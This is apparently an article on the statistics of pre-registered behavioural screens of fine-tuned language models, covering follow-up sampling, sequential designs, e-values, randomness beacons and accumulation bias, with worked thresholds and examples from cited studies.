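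| Settings | Temperature, system prompt, length limit and software as in the first screen |
| Seeds | Computed from this document, the prompt's number and a public random number that appears after registration |
| Judge | The same model version, instructions and cut-offs; the judge does not see which model wrote a response |
| Failed calls | Up to five repeats with the same seed if the server returns no text; all attempts logged |
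| Unusable responses | Never replaced; they count as misses in the test for presence and as hits in the test for absence |
| Verdicts | "Present" with 5 or more hits; "absent at the rate that matters" with 3 or fewer, if the positive control passed; "undecided" otherwise |
| First data | The verdict uses only the new completions; any combined estimate is secondary |
| Further sampling | One more successor at most, and only after "undecided" |

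The three hits in the first screen are too few to give a good estimate of how strongly completions of the same prompt resemble each other, so sampling each prompt once is safer than guessing the correlation. The researcher measured the 2% control rate on other prompts, and the comparison model might produce hits more often on the new ones. Testing that model first lets the researcher correct the threshold before testing the fine-tuned one. A threshold of five hits keeps the false positive rate under 5% for control rates up to 2.5%. If the measured rate is higher, the researcher uses the lowest threshold that keeps false positives under 5% at that rate.

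The rule for unusable responses is deliberately strict. Four are enough to prevent a verdict of absence, which is appropriate when the verdict could have changed if all four had been hits.

The next table shows how often the specification would lead to each verdict if every response is usable and the positive control passes.

| Verdict | New hits | True rate 2% | True rate 5% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
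| Present | 5 or more | 2.0% | 35.1% | 90.1% |
| Undecided | 4 | 5.1% | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Absent at the rate that matters | 0 to 3 | 92.9% | 44.9% | 4.1% |

The limit on further successors matters even though each one has its own valid threshold. A researcher who kept registering successors like this until one passed would have a 9.7% chance of a false positive within five attempts.

### How others can check the order

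A plan in the researcher's own files keeps them from misremembering what they intended, but it proves little to anyone else. A sceptical reader needs to know when the plan was written, where the seeds came from and whether there were other plans.

The date is the easiest part. Git, the software most programmers use to record changes, takes the time of each change from the author's own computer, so the author can alter it. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a registered replication with language models, instead cites the activity log of the hosting site GitHub. The team uploaded the protocol, prompts and code to a public repository before the first call to the models under test. Before each later stage, their software checked the frozen record and stopped if anything had changed.

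Researchers who can't publish their prompts, perhaps because the prompts are dangerous or would end up in training data, can publish a hash of the file and release the file later. Someone else has to record the hash at the time, because otherwise readers have only the author's word for the date. Xun used MD5, but since 2004 cryptographers have known how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a dishonest author could prepare two plans and reveal whichever suited the results. SHA-256, the usual replacement, has no known weakness of this kind.

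For the seeds, researchers can borrow a method from auditing. A randomness beacon is a public service that releases a new random number at fixed times. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a scheme in which the auditor first publishes a statement *S* and then computes the seed from it and a later beacon value *R*:

$$\text{seed} = \mathrm{Hash}(S \,\|\, R)$$

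The bars mean the two are joined end to end. Because *R* is unknown when *S* appears, nobody can choose a plan based on the batch it will produce.

*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) examines whether the format of a written theory affects the program that a language model builds from it, and uses this method to assign the formats at random. A behavioural screen could derive its seeds in the same way. The study's plan also guards against fetching several beacon values and keeping one. It names a single value, due two hours after a recorded starting point, and allows the software to download it only once.

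A random number gives weaker protection if the researchers know it before they finish their plan. *TypedCSIP* (2026) derived the training seeds for a classifier of legal texts from the hash of an earlier registration. The researchers could not choose that hash, but they knew it before they finished the new plan. A less scrupulous team could have tried several ways of turning the hash into seeds and registered the one that gave the best models.

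Even with a beacon, a researcher could register 20 slightly different plans, each with its own seed because the seed depends on *S*, then run them all and report only one. Registration therefore has to be public, and each version should refer to the one before. *Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries* (2026) does this for software tests in another field, where every frozen record names the record it replaces. A researcher could still run a later version and never report it, but the public entry would show that a result was missing.

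Some companies don't let users set the sampling seed. In that case the beacon can select the prompts from a longer published list, much as election auditors draw ballots from a list they finalized beforehand. This protects the choice of prompts, but the researcher could still redraw the responses in secret.

### Follow-ups in published studies

The closest published case to the example is Xiao (2026), *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, where the first result was inconclusive. Xiao fine-tuned a small language model to complete programs that draw three-dimensional parts. A header before each program listed features the part should have. Xiao tested whether a wrong header makes the model do worse than one trained without headers. The first evaluation covered 38 different programs. The model given wrong headers did worse with all three training seeds, but when the headers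 were written as text, the difference was significant for only one seed.

For the replication, Xiao froze a plan with 400 new programs, the decision rules and the analysis scripts. A wrong header did significant harm in all six comparisons (three seeds, each with two header formats). However, many of the programs gave the model duplicate inputs, so there were only 298 distinct inputs. When Xiao counted only distinct inputs, five of the six comparisons remained significant. Xiao uses this stricter count for the main claim.

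The study also needed a control model, trained on headers that belonged to other programs, to check that the harm depended on what the headers meant. Xiao froze the plan for this step before the control model had produced any data on the new programs, so the model's results could not have influenced the test. Xiao never pools the old and new samples, because they contain different mixtures of parts and the models generated them under different length limits.

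Passos Renor's follow-up, which did not involve a fine-tuned model, had its own registered test but was too small. In the first 48 pairs of runs, the agent solved 29 tasks with the reminder and 25 without, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.22). After seeing this result, Passos Renor registered 50 more tasks before running any of them. The agent solved 18 of these with the reminder and 23 without (p = 0.125). The combined result for all 98 tasks, which the plan required to be secondary, showed almost no difference.

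The extension used 50 tasks because only 50 valid ones remained. Running the same task twice without the reminder changed the outcome for 9 of 48 tasks. With that much noise, the extension had 80% power only for effects of about 17 percentage points or more. If an effect of 8 points matters, detecting it with the same power would take about 230 pairs, more than twice the number of valid tasks. A power calculation beforehand would have shown that the extension was unlikely to settle the question. The registered plan was still useful, because simply adding tasks and pooling the results would have hidden that the two halves showed effects in opposite directions.

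*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reported no effect in its main test, which covered only 12 of the 23 open models in the registered plan. The researchers then added three of the remaining models under a rule they timestamped before generating any new responses. The paper's table of amendments has a column for the evidence that existed when the researchers wrote each amendment, and the entry for this one shows that they already had the null result. The column is worth copying because readers need this information to judge a late change.

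When a registered test fails because of a flaw in the test, researchers can fix it and try again on new data. Xu, Chen and Li (2026), in *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification*, did this with models that predict how living cells respond to light, not with language models. Their first registered analysis missed the response in cells known to have it, because its statistic magnified small errors in the predictions. They used synthetic data to choose a new statistic, which detected the response in the same recordings. They labelled that reanalysis exploratory. They then registered the new statistic before obtaining another recording, which nobody involved had opened, and the statistic detected the response there too.

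Sion decided against a follow-up study after working with a model that nobody had fine-tuned for the purpose. Sion tried to train a probe, a small program that reads a model's activations, to identify steps on a path that the model had not chosen. Sion set aside a sealed test set and used it once. The probe was right on 2.0% of the test pairs, against 19.5% for a method that used only the text and the model's choice, so the hypothesis failed by the registered criterion.

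In later work on the development data, the probe could not reliably read even labels that appeared in the prompt. This made it a poor instrument for anything subtler, and may explain why the first attempt failed. Under Sion's protocol, the test data were by then "consumed", meaning that no later analysis could use them to confirm the hypothesis. This ruled out repairing the probe and running it on the test set again, because the repair would have been designed with knowledge of how the first attempt had failed on those same problems.

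Sion instead redesigned the task and labelled the new work exploratory. The improved probe passed its positive controls but identified the unchosen path only 52.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing (p = 0.18). Sion decided not to build a new sealed test because, with about 600 groups of problems, it would have had about 35% power if the true advantage were about 2 points, as seen in development. Declining an underpowered test is sensible, but Sion based this calculation on an observed effect. If Sion had first decided how large an advantage would matter, 600 groups might have been enough to rule out an advantage of that size.

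## Rules for combining a first screen with later samples

The specification for the three hits bases its conclusion on 78 new completions and ignores the first 60. Other analyses can use both batches, but nearly all of them require the researcher to have chosen the rule before the first screen. The valid options therefore depend on whether the researcher intended from the start to continue if the screen failed, or decided to only after it had failed.

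### A second stage planned before the first

Doctors testing a cancer drug do not want to treat 30 patients if none of the first nine responds. In 1989 the statistician Richard Simon published a two-stage design for such trials, which stops the trial after the first stage if too few patients respond. *Two-stage single-arm trials are rarely reported adequately* (2020) lists the four numbers that define the design: the size of the first stage, the total size, and the highest number of responses that counts as failure at the end of each stage. Among the combinations that meet given error and power requirements, Simon's "optimal" design has the smallest average number of patients if the drug is useless, and his "minimax" design has the smallest maximum number.

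*A New Approach to Designing Phase I-II Cancer Trials for Cytotoxic Chemotherapies* (2014) uses one of Simon's designs to distinguish a response rate of 5% from one of 25%. The trial stops if none of the first 9 patients responds. Otherwise it adds 21 patients, and the drug passes if at least 4 of the 30 respond. If the true response rate is 5%, the trial stops early 63% of the time and needs 17 patients on average. A single-stage trial of 30 patients with the same threshold would have a false-positive rate of 6.1%. The early stop lowers this to 4.9%, because a few of the stopped trials would otherwise have reached four responses by chance.

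In *StatClaim*, Manathunga (2026) reproduced 102 of Simon's published designs and proved their error and power bounds with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. His software does not certify a fixed-size test if the user changes the sampling plan to unspecified "adaptive" sampling, because nobody has justified the error rate, though it may not be too high.

Simon's design can stop early only for failure, whereas the screen in the example can also pass after 60 completions. Suppose the researcher had decided before the first completion to add 60 more completions whenever the screen failed. The ordinary thresholds of 4 hits in 60 and 6 in 120 would then give an overall false-positive rate of 5.2%. Requiring 7 hits in 120 instead of 6 lowers the rate to 3.7%. The table compares this correction with two others.

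| Rule | False positives (true rate 2%) | Passes at 5% | Passes at 10% | Average completions at 2% | Average completions at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 60, otherwise 6 in 120 | 5.2% | 59.6% | 98.6% | 118 | 68 |
| 4 in 60, otherwise 7 in 120 | 3.7% | 48.7% | 97.1% | 118 | 68 |
| 5 in 60, otherwise 6 in 120 | 3.6% | 56.3% | 98.4% | 120 | 76 |
| 4 in 60, stop at 0 or 1, otherwise 6 in 120 | 4.95% | 56.6% | 97.6% | 78 | 67 |

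The last rule looks best for most purposes. It stops at the counts that already exclude a rate of 10%, which saves about 40 completions on average when fine-tuning has added nothing. But if the researcher sees one hit and continues when the rule requires stopping, the false-positive rate goes back to 5.2%. For this reason, *An introduction to group sequential methods* (2023) ignores stopping for failure when it calculates the false-positive rate, so the guarantee holds whether or not the investigators stop.

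These rates come from the binomial distribution. *Exact sequential single-arm trial design with curtailment for binary endpoint* (2023) warns that methods based on large-sample approximations can exceed their stated error rate in small trials, and recommends exact calculation. The thresholds depend on the sample sizes, so they need to be recalculated if, for example, a server fault ends the first stage at 55 completions.

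### Spreading the error allowance over several looks

Group-sequential designs extend this idea to more than two stages. With two looks, the overall false-positive rate is

$$\alpha = P_0(\text{pass at look 1}) + P_0(\text{fail at look 1, pass at look 2})$$

where *P*₀ is the probability when the null hypothesis is true. The rule with 4 and 7 hits spends 3.2% at the first look and 0.5% at the second. The rule with 5 and 6 hits spends 0.7% and then 2.9%. It has more power at both true rates in the table, but it uses more completions, because fewer screens pass at the first look.

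Clinical trials use standard versions of both strategies. Pocock's boundary applies the same critical value at every look. With two looks and an overall false-positive rate of 5%, the z-score must exceed 2.18 instead of the usual 1.96. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, from 1979, requires 2.80 at the first look and only 1.98 at the second, so the final test is almost as powerful as if nobody had looked earlier.

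In 1983, Lan and DeMets replaced the list of boundaries with a spending function, which sets how much of the error allowance the trial may have used once a given share of the data is in. If the first look happens after 45 completions instead of 60, the researcher reads the permitted amount off the function and calculates the threshold from it. The researcher still has to fix the maximum sample size in advance and must not let the results influence when the looks happen.

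The simplest method is to divide the allowance between the looks and test each at its own share. Manathunga implements this method for planned interim analyses. It always keeps the overall false-positive rate within the allowance, but it's stricter than necessary when the looks share most of their data. With five looks and a 5% allowance, each look is tested at 1%, whereas Pocock's boundary allows about 1.6%.

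Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, used a first stage that could only stop the study. Jha had removed three quarters of the "experts" (specialised parts that a model switches between) from a 122-billion-parameter model, which made it much worse at programming. He then trained small corrections for the remaining experts and chose the best version on development problems. Before testing it on new problems, he set a two-stage plan that he would not change. To pass the first stage, the corrected model only had to do better on average than the uncorrected one on 64 problems. The second stage used 130 further problems. The corrected model would "lead" only if its advantage was at least 2 percentage points and the 95% interval lay above zero.

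The advantage at the gate was 6.2 points. In the final stage, the corrected model solved 116 problems and the uncorrected one 104, an advantage of 9.2 points with an interval from 3.1 to 15.4. Because the verdict used only the 130 final problems, and a useless correction would fail such a gate about half the time, the gate lowered the false-positive rate. However, the gate's data did not make the final estimate more precise. Jha was also wise to set a low threshold for passing the gate, since neither of his two runs of the gate problems was significant by itself.

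### After a failure that nobody planned for

A fixed-size screen uses its whole error allowance on one decision. Once it has ended with 3 hits, later completions cannot change that result to a pass at the original false-positive rate. A later sample is a new test with its own threshold and error rate.

If a researcher repeats the 60-completion screen with fresh completions and analyses them alone, the second screen has a false-positive rate of 3.2%, whatever happened in the first. But the chance that at least one of the two screens gives a false positive is about 6.3%, the same as when a researcher discards a failed batch and runs the screen again.

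Both figures are correct. A model that training had not changed would pass the second screen alone 3.2% of the time, but it would pass 6.3% of the time at a laboratory that always allows a second attempt. The successor with 78 completions has a stricter threshold, so the combined rate for that pair is 5.2%. Readers can calculate the combined rate only if the researcher reports the first screen.

A laboratory can avoid the problem by writing a standing rule before it screens any model. If the rule allows this successor only after an "undecided" screen with 2 or 3 hits, the whole procedure has a false-positive rate of 3.8%. The laboratory can report that rate because it planned the successor in advance.

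### Leaving the second stage open

Sometimes a researcher expects to continue but cannot say in advance how large the second stage should be. Bauer and Köhne proposed a solution in 1994, the combination test. The researcher calculates a separate p-value for each stage and combines them by a formula chosen beforehand. One formula, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, multiplies them. If neither p-value can end the study by itself, the overall false-positive rate is at most 5% when the null hypothesis is rejected only for

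$$p_1 p_2 \le 0.0087$$

*Optimal monotone conditional error functions* (2024) sets out what the researcher has to fix at the start: the overall level α, a limit α₁ below which the first p-value is enough to pass, a limit α₀ above which the study stops, and a function *A* that gives the level for the second test. They must satisfy

$$\alpha_1 + \int_{\alpha_1}^{\alpha_0} A(p_1)\,dp_1 = \alpha$$

The second stage passes if *p*₂ is no larger than *A*(*p*₁). The researcher can choose its size after reading the first results.

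In the example, allowing a pass at 4 hits in the first screen uses 3.2 percentage points of the 5% false-positive allowance. If the study never stops early for failure, the product of the two p-values must then be at most 0.0052. Three hits in the first screen give a p-value of 0.119, so the second p-value must be at most 0.044, which requires at least 5 hits in 78 new completions. A new test on 78 completions would have the same threshold, but the combined rule guarantees an overall false-positive rate of at most 5%.

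*Enhancing single-arm phase II trials by inclusion of matched control patients* (2020) uses the inverse normal method, which converts each stage's p-value to a z-score and adds the two scores using weights chosen in advance. The first stage's estimate determines the number of patients in the second. If that estimate is poor, the second stage may be too small, which reduces power, or too large, which enrols more patients than necessary, but neither error increases the false positive rate.

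Müller and Schäfer's conditional error principle (2004) goes further by allowing a researcher to redesign a study that had no provision for changes. The conditional error is the probability, given the data so far, that the original test would reject the null hypothesis if it were true. The researcher may replace the rest of the study with any new test whose false-positive rate is no higher than the conditional error.

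Suppose the original plan was to sample 120 completions with a threshold of 6 hits, and the researcher saw 3 hits in the first 60. The original test would pass with 3 more hits, which has a probability of 11.9% at the control rate. The researcher could replace the remaining 60 completions with 200 and require 7 hits from them, because that test's false-positive rate is 10.9%, below the 11.9% allowed. If the true rate is 5%, this change raises the chance of passing from 58% to 88%. The overall false-positive rate stays within the original 3.4%, because the original test's false-positive rates given each possible first half average to 3.4%.

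The conditional error principle can be used only with a complete original design, including the final sample size and threshold, and only before that design ends. For the screen that stopped at 60 completions, the conditional error after 3 hits is zero.

### Multiplying e-values

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against the null hypothesis whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio of 10% to 2% is an e-value, because its average at a true rate of 2% is

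$$\sum_k P(k \mid 2\%)\,\frac{P(k \mid 10\%)}{P(k \mid 2\%)} = \sum_k P(k \mid 10\%) = 1$$

A test can be treated as a £1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet pays back £1 or less on average, so by Markov's inequality the chance of receiving £20 or more is at most 1 in 20. A large payout is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

After the first bet, the gambler can stake the winnings on a second, and the payouts multiply. Let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be the e-values from two successive samples. If *E*₂ averages at most 1 whatever the first sample contained, then

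$$\mathbb{E}[E_1E_2] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[E_1\,\mathbb{E}[E_2 \mid \text{first sample}]\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}[E_1] \le 1$$

The product is therefore also an e-value. Researchers may use the first sample to choose the size of the second, its prompts and the formula for *E*₂, as long as they settle all three before generating that sample. If the claim is about prompts of this kind in general, the second sample should use new prompts, because completions of the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

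Ville's inequality extends the guarantee to every moment at which the researcher might look. If *E<sub>t</sub>* is the running product after *t* completions, then

$$P_0\bigl(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\bigr) \le \alpha$$

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as Markov's inequality made to hold at all times. For a 5% false-positive rate, the threshold is 20, and the researcher can check after every completion and stop whenever they like. Ville's inequality covers looking at one series of data and continuing with it. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) points out that the inequality alone does not justify changing the later experiment. The multiplication argument provides that justification.

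Three hits in the first screen give a likelihood ratio of about 0.97. If the researcher declared the likelihood ratio as the measure of evidence before the first screen, the successor's ratio has to reach 20/0.97, or about 20.5, for the product of the two ratios to reach 20. A successor with 78 completions, scored with the same likelihood ratio, needs 6 hits to do this, one more than a separate test would need.

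Under this measure, 4 hits in 60 would give a ratio of only 5.3 and would not have passed. The condition about declaring the measure is important because a researcher who applies the ordinary threshold of 4, fails and then switches to e-values has two chances to pass, and the total false-positive rate can reach 8.2%.

The choice of alternative also affects which rates the product can detect. If the true rate is 5%, the effects of hits and misses almost exactly cancel, so the ratio of 10% to 2% does not tend to grow, however many completions the researcher adds. A researcher who also wants to detect 5% can average two ratios, one for each alternative, because an average of e-values is also an e-value.

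### Continuing a test with an intermediate outcome

Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, show that ordinary tests can be continued in much the same way. A test usually outputs 1 if it rejects the null hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. In theory, it can also output a value in between, which statisticians traditionally treat as the probability of rejecting by a random draw. Koning and van Meer instead use this value as the significance level of the next test.

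Suppose the first test has an outcome φ₁ whose average under the null hypothesis is at most α. Suppose also that, given this outcome, the second test rejects a true null hypothesis with probability at most φ₁. Averaged over the first test's outcomes, the probability that the second test rejects a true null hypothesis is therefore at most α.

In the running example, the threshold of 4 hits uses 3.2% of a 5% allowance. The researcher could have assigned the remaining 1.8% to the result of exactly 3 hits, which has probability 8.7% at the control rate. That would give 3 hits an outcome of about 0.206, so the successor could have a false-positive rate of up to 20.6%. If the successor had 78 completions, 3 hits among them would be enough to pass, and the overall rate would be just under 5%.

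But the researcher recorded an outright failure, an outcome of 0, so the next test would have to run at a significance level of zero and could never reject the null hypothesis. Koning and van Meer suspect that this is why nobody had proposed the method earlier, since nearly all tests in practice produce an outcome of 0 or 1. Assigning the value 0.206 after seeing three hits doesn't help, because the researcher could have assigned the spare allowance to whichever count turned up.

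They also show how their method relates to e-values. An e-value of 0.97 at an overall level of 5% corresponds to an outcome of 0.97 × 5%, or 4.9%, so a researcher who had declared the likelihood ratio could follow the first screen with an ordinary test at that level. Five hits in 78 would then be enough to pass, whereas the likelihood ratio requires six. But the ordinary test is all or nothing, so if it fails, the product is zero and the series ends. With the likelihood ratio, some evidence would remain after a disappointing second batch.

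### When results decide which studies continue

Laboratories have limited time, so they rarely follow up every screen and continue with the models that look interesting. In *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis*, ter Schure and Grünwald (2019) study the same habit in science at large, where a promising first study is more likely to be replicated than a disappointing one. They call the result accumulation bias.

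This bias arises because long series of studies exist mainly where early results were favourable. Each study is unbiased on its own, because its data are fresh, but the series is biased. This differs from publication bias, in which researchers run a study and hide it, because the missing studies never took place.

One of the paper's examples assumes that there is no true effect and that a significant positive study always leads to another study. A non-significant first study leads to another 10% of the time, a later non-significant one 2% of the time, and a significant negative one never. The example uses extreme numbers to make the bias visible. The combined z-score averages 0.34 among series that reach two studies, 1.05 among those that reach three, and 2.00 among those that reach five, which is above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. A meta-analyst who treated five such studies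 as an ordinary sample would typically find a significant effect.

The same thing happens on a small scale if a laboratory extends only the screens that end at exactly 3 hits. Suppose training did not raise the rate in any model, and every model's true rate is 2%. The extended models had a rate of 5% in their first 60 completions and will average 2% in the next 60. Pooling all 120 completions gives an average of 3.5%, which is too high, while using only the new completions gives the correct average.

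ter Schure and Grünwald argue that no p-value can correct for this in general, because nobody knows exactly how researchers decide what to repeat. Likelihood ratios avoid the difficulty. The decision to run another study depends on earlier results, and the multiplication argument already allows for that. A laboratory can therefore follow up whichever models it likes and multiply their ratios, without describing how it chose them. It does have to include every batch it generated for a model, because leaving out a bad one is publication bias again.

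Likelihood ratios don't correct for the number of models tested. If a laboratory screens 1,000 models in which training added nothing, up to 50 of them on average can pass a threshold of 20. One correction, called e-BH, keeps the average share of false discoveries to at most α. A laboratory that tests *K* models can accept the *k* models with the largest e-values if each of those e-values is at least *K*/(α*k*). With 100 models and a target of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 1,000, while ten discoveries need at least 100 each.

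### What the flexibility costs

A researcher can stop an e-value test at any point or extend it indefinitely, but this flexibility reduces its power at any given sample size. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, compared three tests of whether an average is above zero. For one effect size, a fixed-sample test detected the effect 90% of the time and an e-value test 44% of the time. Their own method calculates at each point the probability, under the null hypothesis, that the planned test would end in a rejection, and stops once this is high enough. It detected the effect 91% of the time, with a maximum sample about 2% larger than the fixed-sample test's. In their typical examples, it also needed about a quarter fewer observations on average when the effect was real.

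Koning and van Meer report a smaller loss. In their example, a fixed test of 100 observations has 91% power, and a test that stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 has 79% power if the researcher knows the true effect size. If the effect size has to be estimated from the data, power falls to 47%. Choosing the smallest rate that matters well puts a researcher somewhere between these two cases.

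The methods that keep nearly full power need a planned final sample size, so they don't allow more samples after a screen has reached that size and failed. E-values have less power because their guarantee also covers unplanned samples.

If the researcher will look only a few times, the threshold of 20 is stricter than necessary. In the example, an e-value test with looks after 60 and 138 completions has a false-positive rate of only 0.8%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a lower threshold can be valid when the last possible look is known in advance. Here the researcher could lower the threshold from 20 to 5, which would raise the false-positive rate from 0.8% to 3.5% and power at a true rate of 10% from 95.1% to 97.9%.

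Early stopping saves the most when the planned sample is much larger than the question requires. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied group-sequential testing with Pocock's method to 206 models that process images and text. Stopping once the confidence interval narrowed to ±2.5 points reduced the evaluation needed by 80%. Their method assumes independent observations, roughly normal test statistics and a number of looks at the data fixed in advance. The normal approximation is reasonable for them because they start with 600 examples, but it would be poor for a screen of 60 samples with one or two expected hits. They say that a user can stop for any reason, but this applies only to stopping early. Adding looks after the last planned one would break the guarantee.

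*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing repeated behavioural screens. The study used language models to search for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. It tested an existing method, repeated-sample probing, which samples each prompt more than once and relies on the searching model's judgement, rather than a statistical test, to determine which patterns are real. Across the group of such methods that included this one, the share of false discoveries ranged from about 40% to 95%, so repeated sampling is clearly not enough without a set standard of evidence.

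The team then used half of the queries for the search and half to test its findings on new responses, and selected discoveries with e-BH. This brought false discoveries down to around the 10% target, but true discoveries fell by 36% on average for the same total number of queries. Their own method, DISCO, recovers some of the loss. It can test a promising pattern again with fresh queries and multiply the e-values, and it drops weak patterns early.

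DISCO obtains its e-values by converting p-values with the formula

$$E = \kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}$$

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. The conversion works for any valid p-value but is expensive. With κ = 0.5, the first screen's p-value of 0.119 becomes an e-value of 1.45, better than the likelihood ratio's 0.97. But a successor converted in the same way would need a p-value of about 0.0013 to bring the product to 20, which takes 7 hits in 78. A researcher who computed both e-values and kept the larger would lose the guarantee.

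Drawing more conclusions also takes more observations. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares one guarantee for an average over several groups of prompts with separate guarantees for each group. In a simplified case with *J* equal groups, the separate guarantees take on the order of *J* times as many observations to reach a conclusion about the average. A researcher with five subjects in the prompt list should decide beforehand whether they need a conclusion about each subject or only one about the average.

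### Matching the analysis to the situation

The table gives a valid analysis for each situation, with thresholds for the running example at a control rate of 2%.

| Situation | Valid analysis | What the researcher must have fixed | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of known size planned before the first screen | Two-stage or group-sequential test on all completions | Sizes and thresholds, before the first completion | 7 hits in 120 if the first 60 fail |
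| Extension planned, but its size left open | Combination test | Overall level, stopping limits and combining formula, before the first completion | Second p-value of 0.044 or less after 3 hits |
| Larger planned screen interrupted before its end | Conditional error principle | The original test, before the first completion; the new test, before new completions | New test at a level of 11.9% after 3 hits in the first 60 of 120 |
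| E-value declared as the measure of evidence | Product of the e-values | First formula, before the first completion; each later formula, before its batch | Successor e-value of about 20.5 |
| Fixed-size screen failed and no extension was planned | New test on new completions only, with both screens reported | The successor's full plan, before new completions | 5 hits in 78; 5.2% chance that at least one screen passes a model with no added behaviour |
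| Many models screened and only some followed up | New completions alone, or e-values over all batches, with a correction for the number of models | The correction and any e-value formulas, before screening | With 100 models and a 10% target, an e-value of 1,000 for a single discovery |
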